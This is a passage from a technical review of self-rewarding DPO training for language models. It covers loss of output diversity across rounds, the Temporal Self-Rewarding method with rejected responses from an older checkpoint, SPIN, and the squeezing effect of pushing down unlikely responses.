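Researchers measure variety in several ways, which can give conflicting results. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams, usually averaged over *n* from 1 to 5. Average embedding distance uses a separate network, such as Sentence-BERT, to turn each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. For problems with a definite solution, researchers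 can also count the different final answers.

Suppose a model answers the question "Tom has 30 apples and gives away 6. How many are left?" three times. The table compares two possible sets of answers. The embedding distances are invented, and the other figures come from counting.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The answer is 24. The answer is 25. The answer is 26. | The answer is 24. We get 24 apples. So 24 are left. |
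| Distinct single words | 6 of 12 (0.50) | 10 of 12 (0.83) |
| Distinct word pairs | 5 of 9 (0.56) | 9 of 9 (1.00) |
| Average embedding distance | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Different final answers | 3 | 1 |

Set 2 is more varied by every measure except the last, but only in Set 1 can a judge prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Most prompts in self-rewarding training are open-ended and have no final answer to count, so researchers would have to measure variety by wording and embeddings.

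Distinct n-gram scores also depend on text length, because longer texts repeat common words more often, so Srivastava compares texts of equal length. Answers tend to get longer in a self-rewarding loop, so the score could fall even if the answers differed as much as before. Embedding distance avoids one uncertainty about Wang and colleagues' cosine, because Sentence-BERT, which produces the embeddings, stays the same in every round.

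### The evidence Wang and colleagues cite

Wang and colleagues attribute the convergence of chosen and rejected responses to "reduced response diversity after reinforcement learning" and cite two papers. In one of them, *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models for random outputs. When asked for a number between 1 and 10, Gemma and Llama-2 chose 5 more than 60% of the time. None of the three models produced all ten numbers in 1,000 attempts. When asked for a random first name 1,000 times, each model gave between 129 and 225 different names, compared with 714 in a same-sized sample from United States birth records.

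These results show that finished chat models can have little within-prompt variety, even when the prompt asks for it. The tests do not compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they do not show that this training was the cause. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-2, which has had no instruction tuning, is far from uniform when it completes a sentence about rolling a die. They raised the number of different names to between 442 and 490 by fine-tuning on more evenly spread answers, which is evidence that low variety is not permanent.

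The other citation is a 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues on how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects generalisation and diversity. It bears more directly on the claim, and later work on preference training also cites it for a loss of diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats reduced variety as a drawback of ordinary RLHF. Its training method raised output diversity by 6% to 18% over an ordinary RLHF baseline on four models. But ordinary RLHF learns from a separate reward model. Its loss of variety makes a similar loss plausible in a self-judged DPO loop, but does not show that variety keeps falling each round, or that this makes the chosen and rejected responses more alike.

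### Repeated training with an answer key

The most detailed measurements over several rounds come from training loops that use an answer key instead of a judge. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024), a different team from the one behind meta-rewarding, trained models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and counted a response as correct if its final answer matched the key. They compared fine-tuning on correct responses, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, and a method that alternates the two.

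Wu, Li and Liu measured variety on Mistral-7B by sampling 50 responses to each problem after every round. Their three measures were distinct n-grams, embedding distance and the share of distinct equations in the mathematical solutions. All three fell under all three training methods, for both correct and incorrect responses. The paper shows these falls in graphs rather than numbers. Meanwhile accuracy rose. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it went from 61.79% after initial fine-tuning to 70.96% in the best DPO round.

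Part of the fall in distinct n-grams among correct responses may be an artefact of set size. As the model improves, more of its 50 responses are correct, and a larger set repeats more n-grams. Results in *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) suggest that set size does affect the score. On GSM8K, where their plain loop got about 70% of answers right, correct responses had a lower distinct n-gram score than incorrect ones (0.345 against 0.454). On MATH, which is harder and where it got about 18% right, correct responses had the higher score (0.647 against 0.557). Embedding distance, which does not depend on set size in this way, was lower for correct responses on both datasets.

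However, set size cannot explain the whole decline that Wu, Li and Liu found. The set of incorrect responses shrinks as accuracy rises, which should raise its distinct n-gram score, but that score fell too. Embedding distance also fell for both correct and incorrect responses. So variety among answers to the same prompt did decline in these loops, which did not use a language model to judge answers.

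Qin and colleagues ran a similar loop on Mistral-7B for six rounds, using DPO with an added term that directly raises the probability of the correct response. Variety declined throughout the plain version of the loop. It declined more with 50 samples per problem than with 10. In the best-performing rounds on GSM8K, the distinct n-gram score for correct responses was 0.309 with 50 samples and 0.345 with 10, though the embedding distances were close, at 0.106 and 0.111. This may be because with more samples, more problems have both a correct and an incorrect response, so there are more training pairs and more updates.

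The model's wording and worked solutions became less varied, but it kept nearly all of its ability to reach a right answer within 50 attempts. Qin and colleagues measured *pass@50*, the share of problems for which at least one of 50 samples is correct. It stayed stable over the rounds, at about 97.5% on GSM8K in the best rounds. That leaves little room to rise, but pass@50 was also stable on MATH, where it was only about 60%.

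Wu, Li and Liu found something similar when they retested a model's starting version on the problems that it had failed and the trained version had solved. With up to 64 attempts at each problem, the starting version solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the training mainly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

### Repeated training with a self-judge

The setup in *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the self-rewarding loop because the model judges its own answers. The researchers used Qwen-1.5 base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. For each problem, the model wrote 128 responses, then reasoned about each one and marked it correct or incorrect. In the main version, they fine-tuned the model on the responses it had marked correct and repeated the process. They also tried reinforcement learning, but not DPO.

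Pass@*k* was used to measure effective diversity. On the 7B model, it rose over the rounds when *k* was small and fell when *k* was large, so the model became more likely to answer correctly within a few attempts but less likely to find a correct answer within many.

An invented example with ten problems shows how both can happen:

| | Problems | pass@1 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Each answered correctly 30% of the time | 30% | nearly 100% |
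| After training | Six always right, four always wrong | 60% | 60% |

After training, the model is twice as accurate on a single attempt, but its answers to any one problem are all correct or all wrong. A judge that scores only correctness would then have no basis for preferring one answer to another. Song and colleagues suggest that a model may converge on wrong answers because it fails to recognise rare correct ones.

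They also measured how much the self-judge's choices helped. Their *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the responses the judge keeps minus the accuracy of all responses. This gap shrank nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of all four sizes.

This gap can shrink without the judge getting any worse. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones. If half the responses to a problem are correct, 67% of the accepted ones will be correct, which is 17 points higher. If 95% are correct, 97% of the accepted ones will be, and the gap is about 2 points. If all the responses are correct, or all are incorrect, the gap is zero. The shrinking gap is therefore consistent with a loss of useful variety, though a worse judge would also produce it.

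Song and colleagues also tried other sources of labels. Pass@*k* at large *k* did not fall when they used the correct answers as labels, but it did when a stronger, still imperfect model judged the answers. The first result agrees with the stable pass@50 that Qin and colleagues found. It suggests that training on self-generated answers need not make correct solutions harder to find, and that judging errors cause much of the decline. The loops with an answer key still lost variety in wording and equations, so accurate labels do not preserve every kind of variety.

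These experiments give reason to expect some loss of variety in self-rewarding training, but they don't measure it. They use mathematics problems, which have fixed answers, and a judge that gives a yes or no rather than a score out of five. They also fine-tune on accepted responses, without DPO's push away from rejected ones.

### Retraining without a judge

Two studies from 2026 retrain small models on their own text with no judge, answer key or preference pairs. Both studies measure variety across pooled text rather than among several answers to one prompt, so they cannot show whether that second kind of variety falls. They are useful mainly for showing how misleading a single measure of variety can be.

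Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, followed five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters over eleven generations, counting the original model as generation zero. Each model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on all of them. By the last generation, GPT-2 was using discourse markers such as "however" and "moreover" 126% more often and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more often. It was using question marks 92% less often and passive constructions 56% less often. Yet its vocabulary had become more varied by one measure, the type-token ratio (the share of different words in each 100-word stretch), which had risen by 10%.

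Liu argues that features decline faster when they require more nested grammatical relations. Across the five models, the rate of decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with this depth of nesting and only 0.23 with a feature's original frequency. Fine-tuning on human text did not produce this pattern. But exclamation marks fell by 99% even though Liu puts them at the shallowest level, and for GPT-2 alone the correlation was not statistically significant.

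Srivastava measured separately how many different words a model uses and how evenly it uses them. After nine generations of training GPT-2 on text sampled at a temperature of 1, a 13,000-word sample contained 24% fewer different words. But the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same fell by almost half, which means that the text's *collision entropy* (−log₂ of that chance) rose by 0.91 bits. The model had lost many rare words and was using the remaining words more evenly.

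This helps explain Liu's rising type-token ratio. In Srivastava's runs, the ratio in 100-word stretches rose from 0.746 to 0.841, meaning that fewer words were repeated within each stretch, while the number of different words in texts of equal length fell by 43%.

The direction of change also depended on the sampling temperature. All of Srivastava's measures fell at 0.7 and rose at 1.25. The temperature at which they switched from falling to rising ranged from about 0.93, for the measure that depends only on the most common word, to about 1.04, for the number of different words. Sampling at a low temperature favours the most likely words, so it can reduce a model's variety even without a judge.

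Self-rewarding experiments have sampled at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.0, a range in which most of these measures change direction. Srivastava's thresholds probably don't apply to these experiments, because his models learn to imitate everything they sample, while DPO learns from the difference between two samples. But the thresholds are still a reason to compare variety across loops only when the sampling settings match.

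The table sets these designs beside the self-rewarding loop.

| | Source of labels | Training step | Rounds or generations | What happened to variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, plain loop | the model itself | DPO | 4 rounds | not reported |
| Song and colleagues | the model itself | fine-tuning on accepted responses, or reinforcement learning | several rounds | pass@*k* fell at large *k* |
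| Wu, Li and Liu | answer key | fine-tuning, DPO or both | several rounds | wording, meaning and equations narrowed |
| Qin and colleagues, plain loop | answer key | DPO plus a term for correct responses | 6 rounds | wording and meaning narrowed, pass@50 stable |
| Liu | none | fine-tuning on all samples | generations 0 to 10 | mixed, in pooled text |
| Srivastava | none | fine-tuning on all samples | generations 0 to 9 | depended on temperature and measure, in pooled text |

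None of these studies tracks both within-prompt variety and the similarity of chosen and rejected responses in the same self-rewarding run. Song and colleagues come closest. They recorded effective diversity and the benefit of the judge's choices, but their loop has no rejected responses to compare.

### Selection or DPO?

Either the judge's selection of responses or the DPO update could narrow a model's output.

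Selecting responses can make a model's answers less varied even when training only imitates the selected ones. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and its judge accepts 90%, 60% and 30% of them, respectively. A model that perfectly imitates the accepted answers will give the three kinds with probabilities of 65%, 26% and 9%. After another round with the same judge, the probabilities will be 76%, 20% and 3%. The chance that two samples are of the same kind rises from 38% to 50% and then to 62%. If the judge preferred the rarest kind instead, the first round would make the answers more varied.

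Song and colleagues found signs of this effect when they changed the judging method. When the 7B model gave only the probability that a response was correct, without written reasoning, its accuracy on individual problems moved toward 0% or 100% in one round, and the gap immediately fell almost to zero. Judging with written reasoning slightly improved accuracy on most problems and kept the loop useful for longer.

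DPO could add to the narrowing by pushing down rejected responses, because the probability they lose must go to other responses. In the same example, suppose training cuts the third kind of answer from 20% to 5% and the other two keep their relative sizes. They rise to about 59% and 36%, with the most common answer gaining the most. The chance that two answers match rises from 38% to 48%, even though training did not favour either of the remaining kinds over the other. Real updates don't redistribute probability this neatly because of gradient entanglement.

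The available evidence suggests that selection contributes more to the narrowing. Wu, Li and Liu found that DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than fine-tuning on correct responses alone, which is hard to explain if the push against rejected responses causes most of the narrowing. Qin and colleagues tested selection more directly. They removed unusual responses that might be low quality, then built each problem's training set by repeatedly adding the response that increased its variety most. With 50 samples per problem on GSM8K, this raised the distinct n-gram score for correct responses from 0.309 to 0.440 and their embedding distance from 0.106 to 0.145. Accuracy hardly changed, at 71.6% against 71.8%. Both cases used the same loss function, so the choice of responses alone had a large effect on variety. Diverse Preference Optimization, a remedy discussed later, also changes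 how training responses are selected.

These results come from loops with answer keys, and the comparison between DPO and fine-tuning has another weakness, because the two methods may change a model by different amounts. A cleaner experiment would start four loops from one model and use the same prompts and sampling settings in each:

| | Random choice of responses | Judge's choice of responses |
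|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one response | any of the seven | the highest-scored |
| DPO on two responses | any two, labelled at random | the highest- and lowest-scored |

If variety fell only in the loops that use the judge's choices, selection would be the likely cause. If it fell in both DPO loops but in neither fine-tuning loop, DPO would be the more likely cause. With random labels, DPO is as likely to raise a response's probability as to lower it, so these changes should roughly cancel on average, and any steady loss of variety would have to come from some other effect of DPO. If variety fell only in the loop that combines DPO with the judge's choices, the two would be causing the drop together. Researchers would need to compare models that had changed equally from the starting model, since a model that has changed more may have lost more variety for that reason alone.

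The experiment could also test whether lost variety explains why chosen and rejected responses converge. After each round, researchers could embed all seven responses with one fixed network and compare the distance between the highest- and lowest-scored ones with the average distance over all pairs. If both shrank, that would directly support Wang and colleagues' explanation. If only the distance between the highest- and lowest-scored responses shrank, the judge's choices would be the more likely cause. Wang and colleagues have already trained both kinds of model in the table's right-hand column, so anyone with their saved checkpoints could make half of these measurements without further training.

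## Taking rejected responses from an older checkpoint

If a model's worst answers have become too good to serve as bad examples, an older checkpoint can supply worse ones. Wang and colleagues based their remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, on this idea. It takes rejected responses from the model as it was before self-rewarding began (*anchored rejection*) and some chosen responses from a copy that has had one more training run (*future-guided chosen*). On Llama 3.1 8B, it clearly beat the plain self-rewarding loop, but much of the advantage appeared in the first round, before there was any older checkpoint to use.

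### Two training runs per round

The initial model is the one that supervised fine-tuning produces. In each round, the initial model and the current model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scored answer becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the initial model's lowest-scored answer if it scored below all of the current model's answers, and otherwise the current model's lowest-scored answer, as in the plain loop.

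Training the current model on these pairs with DPO produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. The current model scores these too. If the best of them scores higher than the existing chosen response, it becomes the new chosen response, while the rejected response stays the same. A second DPO run then starts again from the current model, using the revised pairs, and produces the model for the next round.

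Here is one prompt in the second round, with invented scores:

| Model | Scores of its seven answers |
|---|---|
| Initial | 2.3, 2.7, 3.0, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.0 |
| Current | 3.7, 4.0, 4.0, 4.3, 4.3, 4.3, 4.7 |
| Future | 4.0, 4.3, 4.3, 4.7, 4.7, 4.7, 5.0 |

The plain loop would pair a chosen response scored 4.7 with a rejected response scored 3.7, a gap of 1.0. Anchored rejection replaces the rejected response with one from the initial model, scored 2.3, which widens the gap to 2.4. A response from the future model, scored 5.0, then replaces the chosen response and widens the gap to 2.7.

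Neither replacement can narrow the gap in the judge's own scores. Wang and colleagues found that their method also kept a wider gap when GPT-4o-mini scored the responses, but the selection rule would tend to produce that result whether or not the wider gap helped the model learn.

The method may also produce more pairs. If the current model gives all seven of its own answers a 5, the plain loop has to drop the prompt, but anchored rejection can still use an initial-model answer that scored 4 as the rejected response. The future model cannot provide a higher-scoring chosen response for such a prompt, because 5 is the maximum score. Wang and colleagues do not report how many pairs each method produced.

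### Results on the 8B model

Because each temporal round trains the model twice, Wang and colleagues compared two temporal rounds with four rounds of plain self-rewarding training. They also tested a version with anchored rejection but no future model, which trains once per round. The table matches the three methods by the number of DPO runs completed. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, then the Arena-Hard score.

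| DPO runs | Plain loop | Anchored rejection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29%, 6.7 | 14.35%, 8.1 | |
| 2 | 17.00%, 7.7 | 20.96%, 10.2 | 20.48%, 11.3 |
| 3 | 17.54%, 9.4 | 24.75%, 11.4 | |
| 4 | 19.92%, 8.8 | 25.73%, 13.4 | 27.94%, 14.6 |

After four DPO runs, the full method led the plain loop by 8.0 points on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard it scored 14.6, compared with the plain loop's best of 9.4, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Anchored rejection alone achieved 5.8 of the 8.0 points, so the future model added little by the end. Wang and colleagues also concluded that the older model mattered more. They reasoned that an improving model gives its own answers consistently high scores, so a worse rejected response widens the contrast more than a better chosen one.

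The confidence intervals cover only variation from the choice of test prompts in the benchmark. Training also involves chance, since a second run would sample different answers and form different pairs. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so how much results vary between runs is unknown.

One number in the table is also uncertain. The preprint's main results and two appendix tables give the full method 20.48% after its first round, but its ablation table gives 24.08%. The other scores for that round match, so 24.08% is probably a mistake. Wang and colleagues' later ICML version may have corrected it.

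The paper describes the comparison as using the same computing resources, but this counts only training runs. With 5,000 prompts per round and seven answers to each, the models must write and judge 140,000 answers in four plain rounds, 210,000 in two rounds of the full method, and 280,000 in four rounds of anchored rejection alone. However, the full method used half as many different prompts as the plain rounds.

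### How much of the gain comes from age?

In the first round, the current model is the initial model, so anchored rejection amounts to drawing fourteen answers from one model, choosing the best of the first seven and rejecting the worst of all fourteen. If the answers' scores are normally distributed, the chosen and rejected answers score about 3.06 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 2.70 for the best and worst of seven. The extra samples, or chance, could explain why anchored rejection alone finished the first round one point ahead of the plain loop.

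Its lead then grew to 4.0 points in the second round and 7.2 in the third, before falling to 5.8 in the fourth. The extra samples were available from the start, so this growth is the best evidence that an older checkpoint helps. It isn't conclusive, because each round starts from the previous round's model and so inherits any earlier lead.

The gains from anchored rejection also slowed. It added 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points to the length-controlled win rate over its four rounds, while the plain loop added 4.6, 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4. If shrinking contrast were the main reason the plain loop slows down, a fixed source of bad answers should have kept the gains going for longer. On Arena-Hard, however, anchored rejection gained 2.0 points in the last round, while the plain loop lost 0.6.

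The full method's first-round result is harder to attribute to the age of the checkpoint supplying the rejected responses, because that round involved only the initial model and a future model trained from it. The method reached 20.48%, slightly above the plain loop's result after four rounds. Extra samples may have contributed, but the improvement probably came mostly from the future model, since anchored rejection alone reached only 14.35% in the first round.

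The future model's answers have the traits that the first DPO run strengthened, and the initial model's worst answers mostly lack them. A second run on such pairs can therefore push the initial model further toward those traits than the first run did. The traits may include better content, but they may also include features such as length.

Two experiments would separate these causes. The first would have the plain loop draw fourteen answers per prompt and pair the best with the worst, which would be about 3.41 standard deviations apart on average if scores are normally distributed. If the loop then performed as well as anchored rejection, the older model would be unnecessary. The second would take the rejected responses from the previous round's model instead of the initial one. If the older model's age matters, this version should do worse in later rounds.

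### Other models and other judges

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four other models. They also repeated the 8B experiment with two versions of Auto-J, the separate judge model, in place of the self-judge. Each AlpacaEval cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate, then the plain win rate.

| Model | Judge | AlpacaEval, plain loop, round 4 | AlpacaEval, temporal, round 1 | AlpacaEval, temporal, round 2 | Arena-Hard, plain, round 4 | Arena-Hard, temporal, round 2 |
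|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | itself | 3.37%, 3.42% | 4.79%, 5.71% | 3.41%, 8.20% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | itself | 19.92%, 19.69% | 20.48%, 19.07% | 27.94%, 29.44% | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | itself | 35.57%, 32.91% | 30.33%, 23.11% | 38.70%, 33.66% | 38.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | itself | 21.53%, 18.14% | 27.85%, 24.78% | 34.01%, 35.90% | 21.5 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B | itself | 25.48%, 27.58% | 32.11%, 32.05% | 30.58%, 35.16% | 12.8 | 15.7 |
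| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto-J 6B | 20.95%, 22.36% | 22.67%, 24.47% | 22.30%, 28.57% | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto-J 13B | 19.59%, 28.94% | 26.61%, 31.30% | 19.87%, 35.40% | 13.8 | 22.4 |

The temporal method did better on all three measures in all seven experiments, though sometimes by a trivial margin. Even without repeated runs, such a consistent overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. Changes in the judge between rounds can't be the only reason for the advantage, because it also appeared in the runs with Auto-J, which stays fixed.

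In all seven experiments except the one with the 70B model, the first temporal round beat four plain rounds on length-controlled win rate. For Mistral 7B, the method's best length-controlled result came in that first round, so an older checkpoint contributed nothing to that result.

The 70B results also give the least support to the claim that similar pairs cause training to collapse. The model kept improving throughout the plain loop, and the temporal method finished only 1.2 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies whatever improvement ordinary self-rewarding produces and would not work without it. The 3B results show this limit, because the plain loop barely improved the model and the temporal method did little better once scores were corrected for length.

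The 8B model's gains were smaller on tests with fixed answers. After two temporal rounds it scored 56.3% on GSM8K, compared with 55.0% after four plain rounds. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, it scored 26.2% against 23.8%, a difference of about four problems. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, with 54.4% against 51.8%.

### Longer answers

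Longer answers explain only a small part of the 8B model's improvement on AlpacaEval. Its answers averaged 2,063 characters after two temporal rounds, compared with 1,882 after four plain ones. The temporal version led the plain loop by 9.8 points before the length correction and 8.0 after it.

The second round looks worse with the 3B model, Mistral 7B and both versions of Auto-J, where it raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled one. The length-controlled rate fell most with Auto-J 13B, from 26.61% to 19.87%, which is below the 21.43% that the plain loop reached with the same judge in its third round. The Arena-Hard score rose from 14.7 to 22.4 over the same round, but Wang and colleagues report that score without correcting for length.

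Anchored rejection could encourage longer answers even if the judge had no preference for them. After the first temporal round, the 8B model's answers to AlpacaEval prompts averaged 1,820 characters, about 500 more than the initial model's. If the difference is similar on training prompts, many second-round examples pair a long chosen response with a short rejected one, and DPO can teach the model to prefer longer answers as well as better ones.

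The 8B results support this explanation only modestly. The second temporal round added 243 characters, slightly more than the 222 added in the plain loop's second round. The four experiments in which the corrected win rate fell would be the best test, but Wang and colleagues do not report lengths for them. Applying a length rule like the one in meta-rewarding to the older model's answers would be another test.

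### Fixing the chosen response instead

SPIN fixes the chosen responses instead of the rejected ones, always using annotated answers. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game between two copies of one model. The copy from the previous round answers prompts from a dataset of annotated answers. The new copy learns to distinguish those answers from the annotated ones, through a loss much like DPO's, and then generates the answers for the next round.

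Chen and colleagues' method doesn't use a judge to score responses. They prove that its objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the annotated ones. The annotated data therefore limit how much the model can improve, whereas a self-rewarding loop can in principle keep improving its chosen responses.

In the original experiments, SPIN improved a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B using 50,000 prompts from a dataset the model had already been trained on. The model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a group of standard tests, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations out of ten, rose from 5.94 to 6.78.

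SPIN did much worse when Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline. Four rounds of SPIN raised the 8B model's length-controlled win rate only from 8.73% to 8.93% and lowered its Arena-Hard score from 6.3 to 4.7. Its MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 4.81 to 5.11. These results do not contradict the original ones, because the models, data and benchmarks were different.

Wang and colleagues also had the judge pick the worst of the model's answers as the rejected response. This version scored 9.82% on AlpacaEval and the same 4.7 on Arena-Hard. A worse rejected response helped little when the chosen one came from a fixed dataset, which suggests that anchored rejection depends on the chosen responses improving.

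### When the rejected response is very unlikely

An older checkpoint's answers may be ones that the current model would rarely write. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage, arguing in their appendix that the model can easily give such an answer a very low probability, which provides a clear signal to avoid it. But Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer can do damage.

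Their argument starts with how a language model picks a token. It gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose training pushes down token *i*, and a gradient step of size η acts directly on the logits. The logit of each token *j* changes by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,\big(\pi_j - \mathbb{1}[j=i]\big)$$

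where π_*j* is the token's current probability and the last term is 1 for the token that training pushes down and 0 for all others. The logit of token *i* falls. Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the likeliest token gains most.

The table works this out for four tokens with η at 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
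| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, the least likely token, frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains nine points, mostly from B and C. If C belonged to a good answer, that answer would become about half as likely even though it never appeared in the update. Pushing down A, by contrast, makes all the alternatives more likely. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the *squeezing effect* and show that it gets stronger when the model is already confident and when the rejected option is unlikely to begin with.

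DPO pushes the chosen response up at the same time, which removes part of the squeezing. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes start from the same probabilities, so the terms in π cancel and only the logits of the two competing tokens change. After that token, the contexts differ, so nothing cancels the squeezing along the rest of the rejected response. This squeezing can spread to other responses because they all depend on the same network.

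Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on fixed sets of preference pairs. The chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated text all became less likely. Meanwhile, they took the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, and the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens show where the probability went, but they don't necessarily form a response the model would write.

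They then made the rejected responses more likely before DPO by fine-tuning one model on both the chosen and rejected responses. For comparison, they fine-tuned another on the chosen responses alone. ChatGPT preferred the first model's answers 47% of the time before DPO, 65% after two passes of DPO and 69% after four. With Claude 3 as the evaluator, the figures were 47%, 52% and 60%. Fine-tuning on the rejected responses first made it more useful for DPO to lower their probability later, as the squeezing account predicts.

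Later work uses the same analysis. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adopts the simplified setting and notes that several of its effects also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other methods that lower the probability of some outputs, including GRPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that handle images and text, and links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already distinguishes from chosen ones. It argues that DPO's weight often doesn't reduce their influence enough.

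By this account, the plain self-rewarding loop is fairly safe because both responses come from the current model and are already likely under it. Anchored rejection is less safe, and becomes less so each round as the current model moves away from the initial one. Ren and Sutherland warn that squeezing could have worse consequences in loops that train repeatedly on their own output. They give self-rewarding as an example but did not test such a loop.

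The danger may be small over a few rounds. Wang and colleagues trained for one pass in each DPO run, compared with eight in Ren and Sutherland's experiment, and anchored rejection alone kept raising the Arena-Hard score for four rounds. But squeezing might not lower a win rate, because it could make a model's answers more alike without making its typical answer worse. Wang and colleagues do not report the probability that the current model gives each rejected response, which would be a more direct check.

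### Rejected responses from a different model

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, give another reason to expect trouble from unlikely rejected responses. With *p_w* and *p_l* as the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the gradients of the DPO loss with respect to them have the ratio

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p_w} = -\,\frac{p_w}{p_l}$$

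If the rejected response is a hundred times less likely than the chosen one, its gradient is a hundred times larger than the chosen one's. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one.

The ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because a small change in the probability of an unlikely response is a large relative change. The loss is written in terms of log-probabilities, and its gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients are on the same scale for individual tokens. The formula therefore does not show that the rejected response affects a language model's parameters much more than the chosen one does.

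Yan and colleagues also differ from Ren and Sutherland, who say the lost probability goes to the likeliest response. Yan and colleagues describe it as dispersing at random. In a toy model with ten possible responses, it went to the two that appeared in no training pair. When the other eight started at 2% each, those two must have started at about 42% each, which made them the likeliest, so the result fits both accounts. But the unseen responses also gained when the other eight started at 12% each, which left only about 2% for each unseen one. It therefore seems that lost probability can also go to responses other than the likeliest.

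Their experiments with language models are closer to anchored rejection. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on maths problems, taking the chosen and rejected responses from different sources. The table shows the percentage of answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks on MATH, which supplied the training prompts, and on SuperCLUE-Math, which did not.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
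|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | (before DPO) | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| dataset solution | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen 7B | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| dataset solution | Qwen 7B | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

The separate test scores are a better guide than the averages that Yan and colleagues emphasise, because they appear to have swapped the two tests' weights when calculating the 13B averages.

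Pairs written entirely by Baichuan2-33B did best on every test, with one tie. The setup closest to anchored rejection paired chosen responses from Baichuan2 with rejected ones from Qwen 7B, an earlier and weaker model. With these pairs, the 33B model gained 2.5 points on MATH but lost 4.7 on SuperCLUE. The 13B model got worse on both, but its result is harder to interpret because it trained on the larger model's answers instead of its own.

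The pairs that use dataset solutions as chosen responses and Baichuan2 outputs as rejected ones resemble those in SPIN, and they also gave mixed results. Unlikely text may therefore cause problems whether it is chosen or rejected.

The recorded probabilities do not fully support Yan and colleagues' explanation. Before training, the 33B model gave a typical token in its own chosen responses a probability of about 71%, and one in Qwen's responses about 33%. Training on these mixed pairs cut the probability for Qwen's responses to 24% but left that for the chosen responses almost unchanged. In the more successful run, which used only Baichuan2 responses, the chosen responses became very slightly less likely. A falling probability for the chosen responses therefore cannot explain why the mixed pairs did worse.

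Style may be the better explanation. When different models write the two responses, DPO can lower its loss by learning to avoid the other model's phrasing, which has little to do with correctness. An initial checkpoint resembles the current model far more than Qwen resembles Baichuan2, so this problem should be milder with anchored rejection. It would still grow as self-rewarding changes the model's style. DPO could, for example, use the 500-character difference in average length to tell the responses apart.

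Weakening the push against rejected responses can also make a model's output worse. Yan and colleagues gave the two responses separate values of β and tested the 33B model on writing Chinese poems. With β at 0.1 for the chosen response, lowering it for the rejected response improved the poems until it reached about 0.08, and lowering it further made them worse. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests a reason: learning from rejected responses may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. In its experiments, the part of the loss that covers rejected responses at first restrained the pull toward chosen responses, and later in training it shaped the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data.

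## Other changes to the pairs, the judge and the data

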